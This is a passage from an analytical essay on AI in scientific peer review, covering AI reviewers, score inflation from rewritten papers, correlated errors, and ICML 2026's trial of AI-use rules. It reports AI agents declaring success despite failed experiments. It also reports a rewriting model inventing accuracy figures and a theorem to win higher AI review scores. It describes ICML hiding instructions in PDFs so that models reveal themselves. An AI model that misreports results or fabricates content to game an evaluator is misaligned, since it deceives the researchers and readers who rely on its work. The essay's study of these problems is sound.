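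Authors had also filtered the papers before submitting them. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes AI agents' attempts at four research ideas. Three failed, and the fourth became a paper at Agents4Science. The paper reports that the agents tended to declare success despite obvious failures, so the conference might have received four papers if people had not stopped the three failed attempts.

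### With few people left

Agents4Science can't show whether AI reviewers favour AI-written papers, because all its papers were mainly the work of AI. It also can't show how authors adapt, because it allowed no replies or revisions. The simulation covers both questions, but its papers report experiments that never happened. The conference's data could still provide a partial test of whether AI reviewers favour AI-written work. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* lists the AI scores, the human scores and the degree of AI involvement, so someone could check whether the models' scores exceed the experts' by more when AI did more of the work. Only 79 papers have both kinds of score, so the test would detect only a large effect.

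The project with 936 agents did include human papers for comparison, and its results don't fit a general preference for AI papers. According to Maier, two Gemini models rated 202 of the agents' studies and 202 matched human preprints on ten-point scales. The agents' studies scored about two points higher on rigour and slightly lower on novelty and significance. But the whole advantage came from one laboratory, whose agents followed a structured procedure for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories scored about the same as the human papers. If Gemini gave every AI-written paper a clear bonus, these studies should have scored higher than the human papers too, unless they were worse in substance and the bonus made up for it. That is possible, because a separate comparison found that only 20% of the agents' studies in one research area introduced anything new, such as a method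 or benchmark, compared with 90% of human conference papers.

That question can't be answered without human judges, but some developers now use AI reviewers to measure how good their AI scientists are. Nam and colleagues report that two AI reviewers rated ScientistTwo's papers above the average for papers accepted at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. Those scores may reflect real merit, since the team also re-ran the code and reproduced the reported results. They may also be inflated by as much as Li and colleagues found for AI prose, and readers couldn't tell from the scores alone.

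Re-running the code avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on how the paper is written. In the agents' journal, an editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into small programs and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, and so did 24 of the 120 minor ones. About half of the major criticisms would therefore have been poor grounds for rejection, but the referees couldn't have known from the text which criticisms would overturn a conclusion.

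The Indian AI lab Lossfunk and the university BITS Pilani built such checks into the rules of CAISc 2026, an online conference modelled on Agents4Science and planned for July 2026. The Agents4Science website still listed only the 2025 edition in August 2026. CAISc 2026's *Call For Papers* describes one track for problems whose solutions a program can verify, such as packing shapes into the smallest space, so style can't affect whether a solution counts as correct. Papers on open-ended questions go to a panel of AI reviewers, and human experts make the final evaluation in both tracks.

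## Rewriting papers with AI and reviewing them again

A high score from an AI reviewer can reflect good research or a prose style that the model tends to rate highly. One way to separate the two is to have a model review a paper, rewrite the text without changing the research, and have the same model review the new version. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports this test. The ICML 2026 position paper argues against letting today's AI systems write reviews.

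### How much the scores rose

Baumann and colleagues drew 60 papers at random from ICLR 2026 and had AI reviewers rate them from 1 to 10, with nearly the same instructions as the AI reviewers at Agents4Science. A rewriting model then received each paper's source text and its AI review, and had to rewrite the paper to score higher while keeping the figures, the tables and roughly the same length. Nobody checked the rewrite before the AI reviewer rated it. Each rewrite cost about $0.25.

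The experiment tested 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, because a result from one pair of models could be a quirk of that pair. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points after rewriting. The rise was statistically significant in nearly every combination, and more papers gained points than lost them with every reviewing model. The gains tended to be larger with OpenAI's reviewing models than with Claude. That could be self-preference, because both rewriting models also came from OpenAI, but Claude gave the rewritten papers higher scores too.

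Luck can't explain the average gain, because Baumann and colleagues rewrote all 60 papers, whereas the simulated conference revised only those with low scores.

An author who has a model review a paper once before and once after rewriting it can't tell a real gain from chance. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had models review the same papers ten times, and the scores GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an unchanged paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.7. If rewriting raised every paper's expected score by 0.45, the second score would be higher than the first only about three times in four.

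The gain of 0.45 also reflects more than style. The rewriting model was given the AI reviewer's objections and had to answer them, which it sometimes did with made-up content. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers that had gained at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper had a new section with invented accuracy figures, and another had a new theorem that the original did not prove. Submitting invented figures is fraud. Five papers with unusually large gains can't show how common such additions were, so the effect of style alone could be well below 0.45. In the simulated conference, where a model polished 40% of a paper's text without answering a review, the gain was 0.25.

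*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and other studies from that year also found higher AI scores after changes to presentation alone. But authors may have less to gain than the comparisons between reworded versions suggest. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared rewordings with the 504 original papers, only two of their six AI reviewers rated the favoured wording significantly higher than the original.

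### Would people have raised their scores too?

The rewritten papers may have been clearer and deserved higher scores. Baumann and colleagues reply that nobody supervised the rewriting, that it added no experiments, and that it was meant to suit the AI reviewer's preferences, not to improve the science. All of this is true, but the papers could still have become easier to read. No human reviewer rated the rewritten versions. The evidence that the changes were cosmetic consists of word counts and the team's inspection of five papers.

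Estimating the interaction effect requires the gain with AI reviewers and the gain with unaided reviewers, and the experiment measures only the first. Unaided reviewers might also have added 0.45 points, or nothing.

Other evidence suggests that clarity isn't the whole explanation. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) covers 99,277 journal articles from Britain's national research assessment. In many fields, long and complex abstracts were more strongly associated with high scores from ChatGPT than with high scores from experts. A preference for readability would have the opposite effect. However, the expert scores were for whole departments, so they measure individual articles imprecisely and would correlate weakly with features of the abstract even if the experts had the same preferences as ChatGPT.

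The experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues avoids that problem because it compares versions of the same paper. Their AI reviewers praised the presentation of some versions more than others, but these differences were almost unrelated to differences in the overall score (a correlation of 0.04). If the models had raised their scores because they found a paper clearer, versions with more praise for presentation should also have had higher scores.

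Human reviewers reward presentation as well, as the language-editing experiment with 30 economists showed. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that people rate identical content lower when the English sounds less native. None of their six AI reviewers gave significantly different scores to native-sounding and non-native-sounding versions, so on this point a second-language writer might get a fairer review from a model than from a person.

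Baumann and colleagues argue that tricks work at a larger scale on AI reviewers than on human ones, because a single rewriting strategy raises scores across models, while a trick that works on one person does not carry over to others. Scores rose with reviewing models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, which supports the claim about AI, but the claim about people is too strong, since the economists tended to favour the same edited papers.

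### Do rewritten papers become more alike?

If many authors rewrote their papers for the same AI reviewers, the papers might start to sound the same. Baumann and colleagues tested this by measuring how similar the papers' abstracts and introductions were before and after rewriting. A program turned each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Two texts count as similar if their lists have large numbers in the same places.

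Counting words gives a simple version of this. Suppose one paper uses "labels" three times, "proteins" never and "method" once, giving the list (3, 0, 1), and another paper has the list (0, 3, 1). Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 3 × 0 + 0 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 1. Dividing by the product of their vector lengths, √10 × √10 = 10, gives a similarity of 0.1, where identical lists would give 1. If a model rewrites both papers so that each uses "method" twice and the other counts stay the same, the similarity rises to 4/13, or about 0.31, although one paper is still about labels and the other about proteins. Real embeddings come from a neural network and also reflect related meanings, so "labels" and "annotations" count as close.

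The average similarity between papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529, which closed only about 6% of the gap to 1, the score for identical texts. Baumann and colleagues call this a large effect because its standardized size is 1.02. But that number matches the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so it measures how consistently pairs moved closer. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 85% of pairs became more similar.

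Sixty papers form 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs, but the study reports 6,903, which is the number for 118 texts. It may have included two versions of most papers. If so, pairing versions of the same paper could have added at most about 0.004 to the average, so most of the 0.032 increase would remain.

A bigger problem is that a single copyeditor with strong habits would also make 60 papers more alike, whatever the reviewers preferred. In this study, two models from one company did all the rewriting, under similar instructions. To attribute the effect to the AI reviewers' preferences, the study would need to compare these papers with ones the same models had rewritten for some other purpose, which it doesn't do.

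Real papers come from many authors with different tools, but they have also converged a little. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) found that AI-assisted publications from other countries became more similar in language to American ones after ChatGPT's release, by 0.2% to 0.5% in the fields it lists. *More of the same?* (2026) found that a growing share of papers contains passages close in meaning to recent work. It compared each paper with a reference sample of fixed size, so the growth of the literature can't explain the rise. The largest increase coincided with the spread of AI writing, though a broader drift towards shared jargon might also have contributed.

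AI use and similarity are also correlated among computer science abstracts. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that, by September 2024, language models had modified 23.0% of sentences in abstracts that closely resembled another, against 18.7% in the others. AI may have made those abstracts alike, or researchers in crowded fields may use it more. Even if AI did cause the similarity, reviewers may have played no part in it, because authors who use the same few chatbots to save time would produce the same pattern.

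### Similar wording or the same criticisms?

AI reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do. In the experiment with 60 papers, the average similarity between two reviews of the same paper was 0.882 for AI reviewers and 0.811 for people. Reviews of *different* papers had an average similarity of 0.646 when GPT-5.1 wrote them, 0.553 when Claude did and 0.470 when people did. The models reused stock questions, and one phrase appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers.

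But all these AI reviews followed the same prompt and template, which would make any texts more alike. Among the 75,800 real reviews at ICLR 2026, where reviewers presumably used various models and prompts, the gap between AI-generated and other reviews was far smaller. Reviews of different papers had a similarity of 0.486 if Pangram labelled them fully AI-generated and 0.467 otherwise. The AI-generated reviews were also longer. Among reviews of comparable length, the figures were 0.480 and 0.471, so length accounts for about half of the gap.

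Baumann and colleagues checked Pangram's labels against 58 cases in which authors had accused a reviewer of using AI. Pangram had flagged 50 of those reviews. They call this check independent, but Pangram's results were on a public website, and some authors may have complained because they had looked up their reviews there.

Comparing embeddings doesn't show whether two reviews share phrases or criticisms. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) therefore uses a model to list the separate problems raised in each review and match them across reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of shared problems divided by the length of the shorter list. If one reviewer raises four problems, another raises ten and they share one, the overlap is 25%.

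At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% in the 2026 reviews to 21.3% in the 2027 reviews. A third review still raised 5.46 problems that the other two did not, about a tenth fewer than the 6.12 a year earlier.

AI is probably not the only cause. The 2027 form replaced "weaknesses" with "critical weaknesses". This may have steered reviewers towards the same main problems, although they didn't list fewer problems. Overlap between reviews that Gusev's detector had not flagged also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%.

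Comparing reviews of the same paper avoids differences between years and forms. In 2026 and 2027, two flagged reviews of a paper overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged ones. Wording explains little of this, because the measured overlap rose by only 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points when a model polished or rewrote old human reviews without changing their content. So AI-assisted reviewers seem to repeat each other's criticisms slightly more. They may also differ from other reviewers in ways unrelated to AI, such as how closely they read the paper.

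The overlap is much larger when models write the whole review. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists judge the individual criticisms in human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. If we pick one criticism from each of two AI reviews of the same paper, they make the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviews.

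Part of that sevenfold gap arises because the AI reviewers made fewer criticisms, about four per paper compared with about nine for people. If two reviewers make the same four criticisms, 4 of the 16 possible pairs of criticisms match, or 25%, but with nine each the maximum is 9 of 81, or 11%. Relative to these maximums, the AI reviewers overlapped about three times as much as people.

The AI reviewers' criticisms were often good, however. The scientists judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were points no human reviewer had raised. An AI reviewer and a human one made the same point in about 5% of pairs, hardly more than two humans did, so including one AI reviewer on a panel of people reduces the diversity of criticisms only slightly. The loss of diversity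 becomes a problem when several reviewers of a paper rely on models.

How similar the reviews are also depends on the AI reviewer's design. *ScholarPeer* (2026) reports diversity scores of 0.43 for human committees, 0.31 for a system that combines several AI agents, and 0.01 to 0.02 for models trained specifically for reviewing. Ho and colleagues add that more varied reviews aren't necessarily better.

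### How much several similar reviews are worth

Baumann and colleagues also tested how well scores predict ICLR's decisions, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting half, so guessing would give 0.5. For example, if two accepted papers have scores of 6 and 5 and two rejected papers have 5 and 3, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and one is a tie, so the AUC is 3.5/4 = 0.875.

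On the 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI-generated review, the AUC was 0.822 for human scores and 0.710 for AI scores. This comparison is a little unfair to the AI reviews, because most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI reviews, and an average of three scores varies less than a single score. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUC was 0.798 for human scores and 0.751 for AI scores, which narrowed the gap from 0.112 to 0.047. Area chairs may also have widened the gap by discounting AI-generated reviews.

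Across the 60 papers, GPT-5.1's and Claude's scores agreed more closely (a correlation of 0.49) than those of two human reviewers (0.14), but AI scores correlated only weakly with human ones (0.15). Reviewers can agree because they both recognize a good paper or because they make the same mistake. If the models agreed only because they both recognized good papers, their scores should predict decisions at least as well as human scores do. AI scores predict decisions somewhat worse, so some of the agreement probably comes from shared errors.

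Averaging reviewers' scores doesn't remove an error they all share, so shared errors do more damage than their size suggests. Suppose a paper deserves a 5, and three unaided reviewers misjudge it by +1, −2 and +1 points. They give it 6, 3 and 6, which averages 5. Three other reviewers use models that all add a point for the prose, and their remaining errors are only +0.5, −1 and +0.5. They give it 6.5, 5 and 6.5, which averages 6. The AI-assisted reviewers are individually off by 1 point on average, compared with 1.33 for the unaided ones, but their average score is a full point too high. Their scores are also closer together, so an area chair would have more confidence in the wrong average.

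A standard formula describes cases between these extremes. If the errors of k reviewers have an average correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. Three reviewers are worth three if ρ is 0, about 1.7 if it is 0.4, and one if it is 1.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven companies on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more models would hardly help, because the formula never exceeds 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. The same calculation gave between 4.0 and 5.8 for people, who evidently share errors too, but fewer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent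 ones, even when they were unanimous.

Neither study involved peer review. Nobody can calculate the correlation for reviewers of papers in the same way, because a paper has no known correct score to measure errors against. But if the correlation were also about 0.4, an area chair with three favourable AI-assisted reviews would have the equivalent of fewer than two independent opinions.

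## ICML 2026: a randomized trial of two rules for reviewers

If AI-assisted reviewers share errors, a conference may want to limit how they use AI. ICML tried this in 2026 by dividing its reviewers between two rules, which it assigned at random for some papers and reviewers. The ICLR studies left it unclear whether AI makes reviewers more generous or generous reviewers are more likely to use AI. Random assignment avoids this problem by putting about equal numbers of generous reviewers in each group.

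### Two rules at one conference

ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes how some senior researchers then told the organizers that a complete ban was unrealistic, while others worried about reviewers who leave the whole job to a model. Two small surveys of past reviewers showed the same split. Of the 74 respondents to the second survey, about 40% strongly preferred to review under a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to use AI. About half said they would require unaided reviews of their own papers.

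ICML therefore adopted both rules. Under the ban, reviewers couldn't use a language model at any stage, except inadvertently in tools such as web search or a spelling checker. Under the permissive rule, they could use one to understand the paper, find related work and polish their text, but not to judge the paper, summarize it or suggest questions for the authors. ICML suggested that reviewers ask the model about difficult concepts while reading, write the summary, strengths, weaknesses and overall judgment without it, and then use it only to polish the text.

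Even a reviewer who follows these steps could be influenced a little, because a model's clear explanation of a confusing paper may make the paper seem better than it is.

Authors could require the ban on AI assistance for their paper or accept either rule. Those who required the ban had to be willing to follow it as reviewers. Kim and colleagues, who ran the trial with the organizers, report that authors required the ban for 7,041 main-track papers (29.4%) and accepted either rule for the other 16,877. Of the 16,824 reviewers who stated a preference, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the permissive rule and 49.9% were happy with either.

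Demand for unaided reviews was much lower than the survey had suggested. With 74 answers, the survey's sampling error is about 11 percentage points either way, too little to explain the drop from 50% to 29%. People who object to AI were probably more likely to answer the survey, or some authors changed their minds once the choice affected their own reviewing.

### How the lottery worked

The trial used two lotteries, and neither overrode anyone's stated choice. One covered the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either rule and assigned 1,686 of them (10%) to the ban. Only reviewers under the ban could review those papers, while reviewers under either rule could review the remaining 15,191.

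The other lottery was for reviewers who were happy with either rule and whose assigned papers all allowed AI. It put 1,008 of them under the ban and 912 under the permissive rule. Because 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group, Kim and colleagues could compare reviews of the same paper written under different rules.

Area chairs rated the quality of each review without knowing which rule the paper followed, so their opinion of the rules couldn't easily influence their ratings. *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* reports that one area chair found not knowing the rule somewhat confusing.

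| Outcome | Papers moved to the ban | Papers left under the permissive rule | Reviews of the same paper: permissive minus ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | – |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | +0.002 |
| Reviewers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | +0.004 |
| Length of reviews (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 | +199 |
| Area chairs' quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

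The choice of rule made no significant difference to acceptance or average scores. Because average scores were almost the same under both rules, the similar acceptance rates are unlikely to result from the correction ICML had said it would make if one group of reviewers scored systematically higher.

Reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5% to 7% longer. In the comparison of papers, they also got slightly better quality ratings, but half of that advantage disappeared after Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. Area chairs tended to rate longer reviews higher, by 0.20 points per 1,000 characters. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS 2022, evaluators gave better ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful content. So people who judge reviews can also reward the form of a text over its content.

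In an anonymous survey that Kim and colleagues ran after the review process, 76% of the reviewers who had used a model said it had improved their reviews, and about as many said it had saved them time. The area chairs' ratings give little support to the claim that reviews improved, but the trial could have missed a moderate improvement for the same reason it could have missed an effect on scores.

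### Scaling the difference in scores

The lottery assigned the rules, but many reviewers ignored theirs. Kim and colleagues ran Pangram's detector on samples of the reviews. It classed 52.2% of reviews as human-written for papers under the ban and 37.0% for papers under the permissive rule, so the two groups' use of AI text differed by only about 15 percentage points. If AI text changed scores, most of the effect would be present in both groups and cancel out of the comparison.

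The 15-point gap includes papers whose authors had chosen the ban. Among papers in the lottery, the gap was about 22 points (58.8% against 37.0%). Among reviewers in the lottery, it was about 13 points (48.2% against 35.4%).

Suppose there are 100 reviews under each rule, and 22 more of them contain AI text under the permissive rule than under the ban. If AI text adds half a point to a review's score, the average of all 100 rises by only 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.11 points. To get back from the average to the effect of AI text, we divide by the gap:

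effect of AI text = difference in mean score / difference in the share of reviews with AI text

Before rounding, the difference in mean score between the two groups of papers was about 0.014 points. The published standard deviations imply a margin of error from −0.02 to +0.05. Dividing by the gaps gives:

| Comparison | Gap in AI text | Difference in score | Implied effect of AI text | Margin of error |
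|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in the lottery | 21.8 points | +0.014 | +0.06 | −0.11 to +0.23 |
| Reviewers in the lottery | 12.8 points | +0.002 | +0.02 | −0.52 to +0.55 |

The comparison of papers is more precise. It suggests that a paper whose reviews all contained AI text would score between 0.11 points lower and 0.23 points higher than one with only human-written reviews. At ICLR, scores in AI-assisted reviews were 0.14 to 0.25 points higher. ICML's scale is shorter, so the proportional difference there would be 0.08 to 0.14 points. This is well within the trial's range, so the trial doesn't contradict the evidence of leniency at ICLR.

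The acceptance rates are even less informative. They differed by half a percentage point, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way. After the same scaling, AI text in every review could do anything from lower a paper's chance of acceptance by about 12 percentage points to raise it by about 8.

These estimates assume the gaps in AI text are exact, although Pangram checked only a few hundred reviews per group. The gap between the papers could be as small as 12 points, which would raise the upper end of the margin from 0.23 to about 0.4.

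The calculation also assumes that the rule affects scores only through AI text in the reviews. This is doubtful for the comparison of papers, because moving a paper to the ban also changed its pool of reviewers to include those who preferred the ban and exclude those who preferred the permissive rule. If reviewers who like AI are stricter or milder for other reasons, that difference is part of the 0.014. The comparison of reviewers avoids this problem, but its margin of error is too wide to help much.

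Pangram may understate how far the two groups differed in their use of AI, because it labels most carefully polished reviews as human and cannot detect uses that leave no trace in the text, such as asking a model to explain a proof. The true effect of using AI would then be smaller than the table suggests. In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban and 91.5% of those under the permissive rule said they had used a model in some way. Dividing by this gap of 69 points gives an implied effect of only 0.02, with a margin from −0.03 to +0.07. But the survey covers a small, self-selected group, and some respondents may have hidden their use.

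The most important limit is that the estimate describes only reviewers whose behaviour depended on the rule. Someone who uses AI despite a ban would have used it under either rule, so the trial can't measure how AI affects that person's scores. Reviewers who let a model judge the paper may well be among those who don't care about the rules. The trial is therefore good evidence that a conference can allow limited AI help without changing its scores much, but weak evidence about these reviewers.

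### The trial didn't look at AI-assisted papers

Kim and colleagues measured AI text in reviews but not in papers, so the trial did not test the interaction effect, the extra points that AI-assisted papers may receive from AI-assisted reviews.

An average close to zero doesn't rule out a bonus for AI-assisted papers. Suppose a fifth of the papers were AI-assisted, and the permissive rule raised their scores by 0.07 points but didn't affect the others. The overall average would rise by 0.2 × 0.07 = 0.014 points, which is the difference the trial found. Scaled up by the gap in AI text, those 0.07 points would mean a bonus of about 0.3 points for each AI-assisted review of an AI-assisted paper. Chance could also produce the same average if there were no bonus.

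ICML could still run the test, since it has all the papers. It would need to identify the AI-assisted papers with a detector, then calculate how much higher scores were under the permissive rule than under the ban, separately for AI-assisted and other papers. The difference between these two numbers would estimate the interaction. The lottery decided which rule applied, so better papers couldn't systematically end up with one kind of reviewer, as they could in the ICLR data.

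Such a test would be less precise than you might expect from the size of the conference. If a fifth of the papers were AI-assisted, only about 340 of the 1,686 papers that the lottery moved would be AI-assisted. The margin of error for the interaction would be about 0.09 points either way, or 0.43 after scaling. Moving half of the eligible papers instead of a tenth would reduce the scaled margin only to about 0.25. The plausible range for the bonus from ICLR, 0 to 0.2 points, corresponds to 0 to 0.11 on ICML's scale. To detect a bonus of that size, a conference would have to make the two groups differ much more in how they use AI, for example by providing the tool itself.

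The trial also excluded area chairs. ICML gave them no specific guidance on AI, and 75 of the 160 in the survey had used it, most often to edit text or combine reviewers' views. Since the trial didn't randomize their use of AI, it can't show whether AI-assisted metareviews make acceptance more likely.

### Marked PDFs

ICML enforced the ban by hiding instructions in the PDFs that reviewers received. For each paper, it drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added an instruction to include both in any review. A language model would read the instruction, but a person normally wouldn't see it. If both phrases appeared in a review, a model had almost certainly read the PDF and written some of the text.

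This is much stronger evidence than a detector's result because it doesn't depend on style. People who write like a model or in a second language have no more reason than anyone else to use two particular phrases. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, put the chance of even one false match among all the reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000.

A reviewer who noticed the instruction and mentioned it could still include the phrases innocently, so a person checked every match before ICML acted on it.

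In March 2026, ICML announced that it had found AI use in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use it. It deleted the reviews and desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. These papers belonged to 398 *reciprocal reviewers*, authors who must review because their own paper needs reviews. The other 108 reviewers were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. ICML also removed 51 reviewers it had caught using AI in more than half of their reviews, and deleted all of their reviews.

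*AI's latest casualty* argues that those 51 reviewers had in effect let a chatbot do their thinking. That is reasonable to suspect, because someone who repeatedly submits a model's text probably isn't just using it to fix a few sentences. But the phrases don't show whether the reviewer or the model reached the verdict. Agarwal and colleagues say they are not judging the quality of the reviews or the intentions behind them.

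### How many reviewers broke the ban?

The 795 reviews are 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. Agarwal and colleagues describe them as about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people under the permissive rule, who couldn't break the ban. In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model. Pangram found AI text in 47.8% of reviews for papers under the ban.

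The first two figures are closer than they look, because one is a share of reviews and the other is a share of people. About 11,000 reviewers were under the ban, so the 506 are between 4% and 5% of them. A person who used AI in one of five reviews counts fully in this figure and in the survey, but only one of their five reviews counts towards the 1.5%.

The marks miss most AI use by design. They work only when a model reads the marked file and the model's own wording ends up in the review, so they can't detect a reviewer asking a chatbot to explain a theorem. Models sometimes fail to follow the hidden instruction, but this explains little of the gap. In ICML's tests before the deadline, most models followed it more than 80% of the time. At 80%, the 795 reviews would correspond to about 1,000 that the marks could have caught, still less than 2% of the total.

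The survey covers every kind of use but relies on honest answers. Only 1,486 of about 20,000 reviewers and area chairs answered, and Kim and colleagues left out the people ICML had caught. Reviewers with a top award were overrepresented, though correcting for this hardly changes the result (23.3%). Anonymity makes it easier to admit to breaking a rule, but people who had broken one may have been less willing to take part.

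Pangram's figure has the opposite weakness, because it can include text that the ban allowed, such as text edited with grammar checkers, some of which now contain language models. But if these checkers leave traces as rarely as Grammarly did in Saha and colleagues' test, they would explain less than a quarter of the 47.8%, even if every reviewer under the ban had used one. Tools that rewrite whole sentences could explain more.

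Counting reviewers rather than reviews can't explain the gap between the survey and the detector either. If almost half of the reviews contain AI text, roughly half of the reviewers or more must have used AI, unless those who used it wrote far more reviews than the rest. So the true share of rule-breakers is probably well above 22.5%, though some of the reviews Pangram flagged will have been within the rules.

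Reviewers also broke the permissive rule, with 36.5% of those surveyed under it reporting at least one forbidden use. About 24% had asked a model to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16% had it draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% had it identify strengths or weaknesses. These uses matter more for the feedback loop than polishing does, because they give the model a part in the assessment. One respondent admitted that a model may sometimes have led them to change their final judgment.

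Many reviewers who acknowledged inappropriate or borderline use blamed the workload or said the limits were unclear. ICML had aimed for five or six papers per reviewer and refused requests for a lighter load. The rules also didn't cover some common uses, such as checking a paper for technical errors, which 41% of reviewers under the permissive rule had done with a model. Asking a model whether a proof is correct means getting help with judging the paper.

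### Rejecting reviewers' own papers

The main argument for the 497 rejections is that the reviewers had agreed to the ban. ICML didn't impose it on anyone who had asked for the permissive rule, so every reviewer caught had either chosen the ban or said that either rule was fine. Some authors had also submitted their work on the condition that reviewers wouldn't use AI, and they had a right to expect ICML to enforce that condition.

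ICML had also warned reviewers about the penalty. Its *Peer-review Ethics* warns that reviewers who break the AI rules may have all their own submissions rejected, regardless of merit. When submissions opened, *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, gave a similar warning about neglecting reviewing duties. Conferences have few other ways to make unpaid reviewers take a rule seriously, and almost all authors care about their papers under review.

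The strongest objection is that the penalty also fell on co-authors who had broken no rule. ICML had 76,159 authors and 24,661 papers, an average of at least three authors per paper. If the rejected papers were typical, the penalty probably affected more than a thousand such co-authors. The rejections also had nothing to do with the quality of the research. At the usual acceptance rate, ICML would have published about 130 of the 497 papers.

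The penalty was also uneven. A reciprocal reviewer caught in one review lost a paper, the same penalty as for one caught in most of their reviews, while the 108 people caught who weren't reciprocal reviewers lost none. Most people who broke the ban went unpunished. If between a quarter and a half of reviewers under the ban used AI, ICML caught roughly one in five to one in ten of them. At those rates, and with 27% of papers accepted, a reviewer who broke the ban reduced the chance of getting an average paper accepted by only about 3 to 5 percentage points. Some will have thought saving several hours of work was worth that risk. Critics in the survey said unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors".

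Enforcement also created work for area chairs, who had to find replacements for some of the deleted reviews. Agarwal and colleagues expected some reviewers to stop responding after their papers were rejected.

On balance, ICML had good grounds to punish the reviewers, because its evidence was far better than a detector's and they had agreed to the rule. The objection about co-authors is harder to answer. Some survey respondents suggested barring offenders from submitting for several years, which would be fairer because future co-authors would know about the penalty before starting a joint paper. Either penalty protects trust more than it weakens the feedback loop, because reviewers can still let a model influence their scores without pasting in its text.

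Most survey respondents who commented on enforcement thought any rule about AI would be extremely hard to enforce. Many wanted to hold reviewers responsible for the quality of their reviews rather than police their use of AI. Others wanted conferences to provide an approved model and record how reviewers use it. One reviewer who had avoided AI feared a future "where LLMs are used to write papers that pass LLM reviews", which is the most extreme form of the feedback loop.

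*New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027* (Huang, Mairal and colleagues) announces the call for papers, with a submission deadline of January 22. Weijie Su, one of the 2027 program chairs, worked on the 2026 trial. ICLR has kept a single rule for all its reviewers in 2027, and advises those who want a model's help to consider submitting their own unedited text instead.

In its survey, ICML also asked about adding fully automated, clearly labelled reviews alongside the human ones. Of 1,457 respondents, 53.9% supported a trial, most of them only if authors could choose whether to take part. Another 29.9% opposed it, and the rest were unsure.

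## AAAI-26: an official AI review for every paper

ICML only asked its reviewers what they thought of fully automated, clearly labelled reviews, but the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence had already tried them. Its 2026 edition received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. The conference recruited over 28,000 people to judge them and also had an AI system review all 22,977 main-track papers that went to full review. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the system they built and a survey of the people who read its reviews.

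### How the system wrote a review

The system ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. In early tests the model misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF, so another program first converted each paper into text with the formulas written out. GPT-5 then examined the paper in five stages:

1. *Story*: whether the paper fills a real gap and the evidence supports its main claim.
2. *Presentation*: whether a researcher can follow it easily.
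3. *Evaluations*: whether the data, comparisons and statistics are adequate.
4. *Correctness*: whether the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables are right.
5. *Significance*: how much the paper adds to published work.

GPT-5 could run code in the evaluations and correctness stages and search the web in the significance stage. It then combined its findings into a draft, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and wrote a final version. A second model flagged reviews with problems such as offensive language, which people then inspected. The whole run took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, covered the cost with free credits.

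Splitting the review into stages helped the system catch more errors. Biswas and colleagues had a model insert 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference. The full system caught 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. The full system did best on correctness errors (76.4%) and worst on significance errors (44.8%). The significance stage alone caught 53.2% of the significance errors, so the final review left out some problems the system had found.

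### How a review without a score can affect the decision

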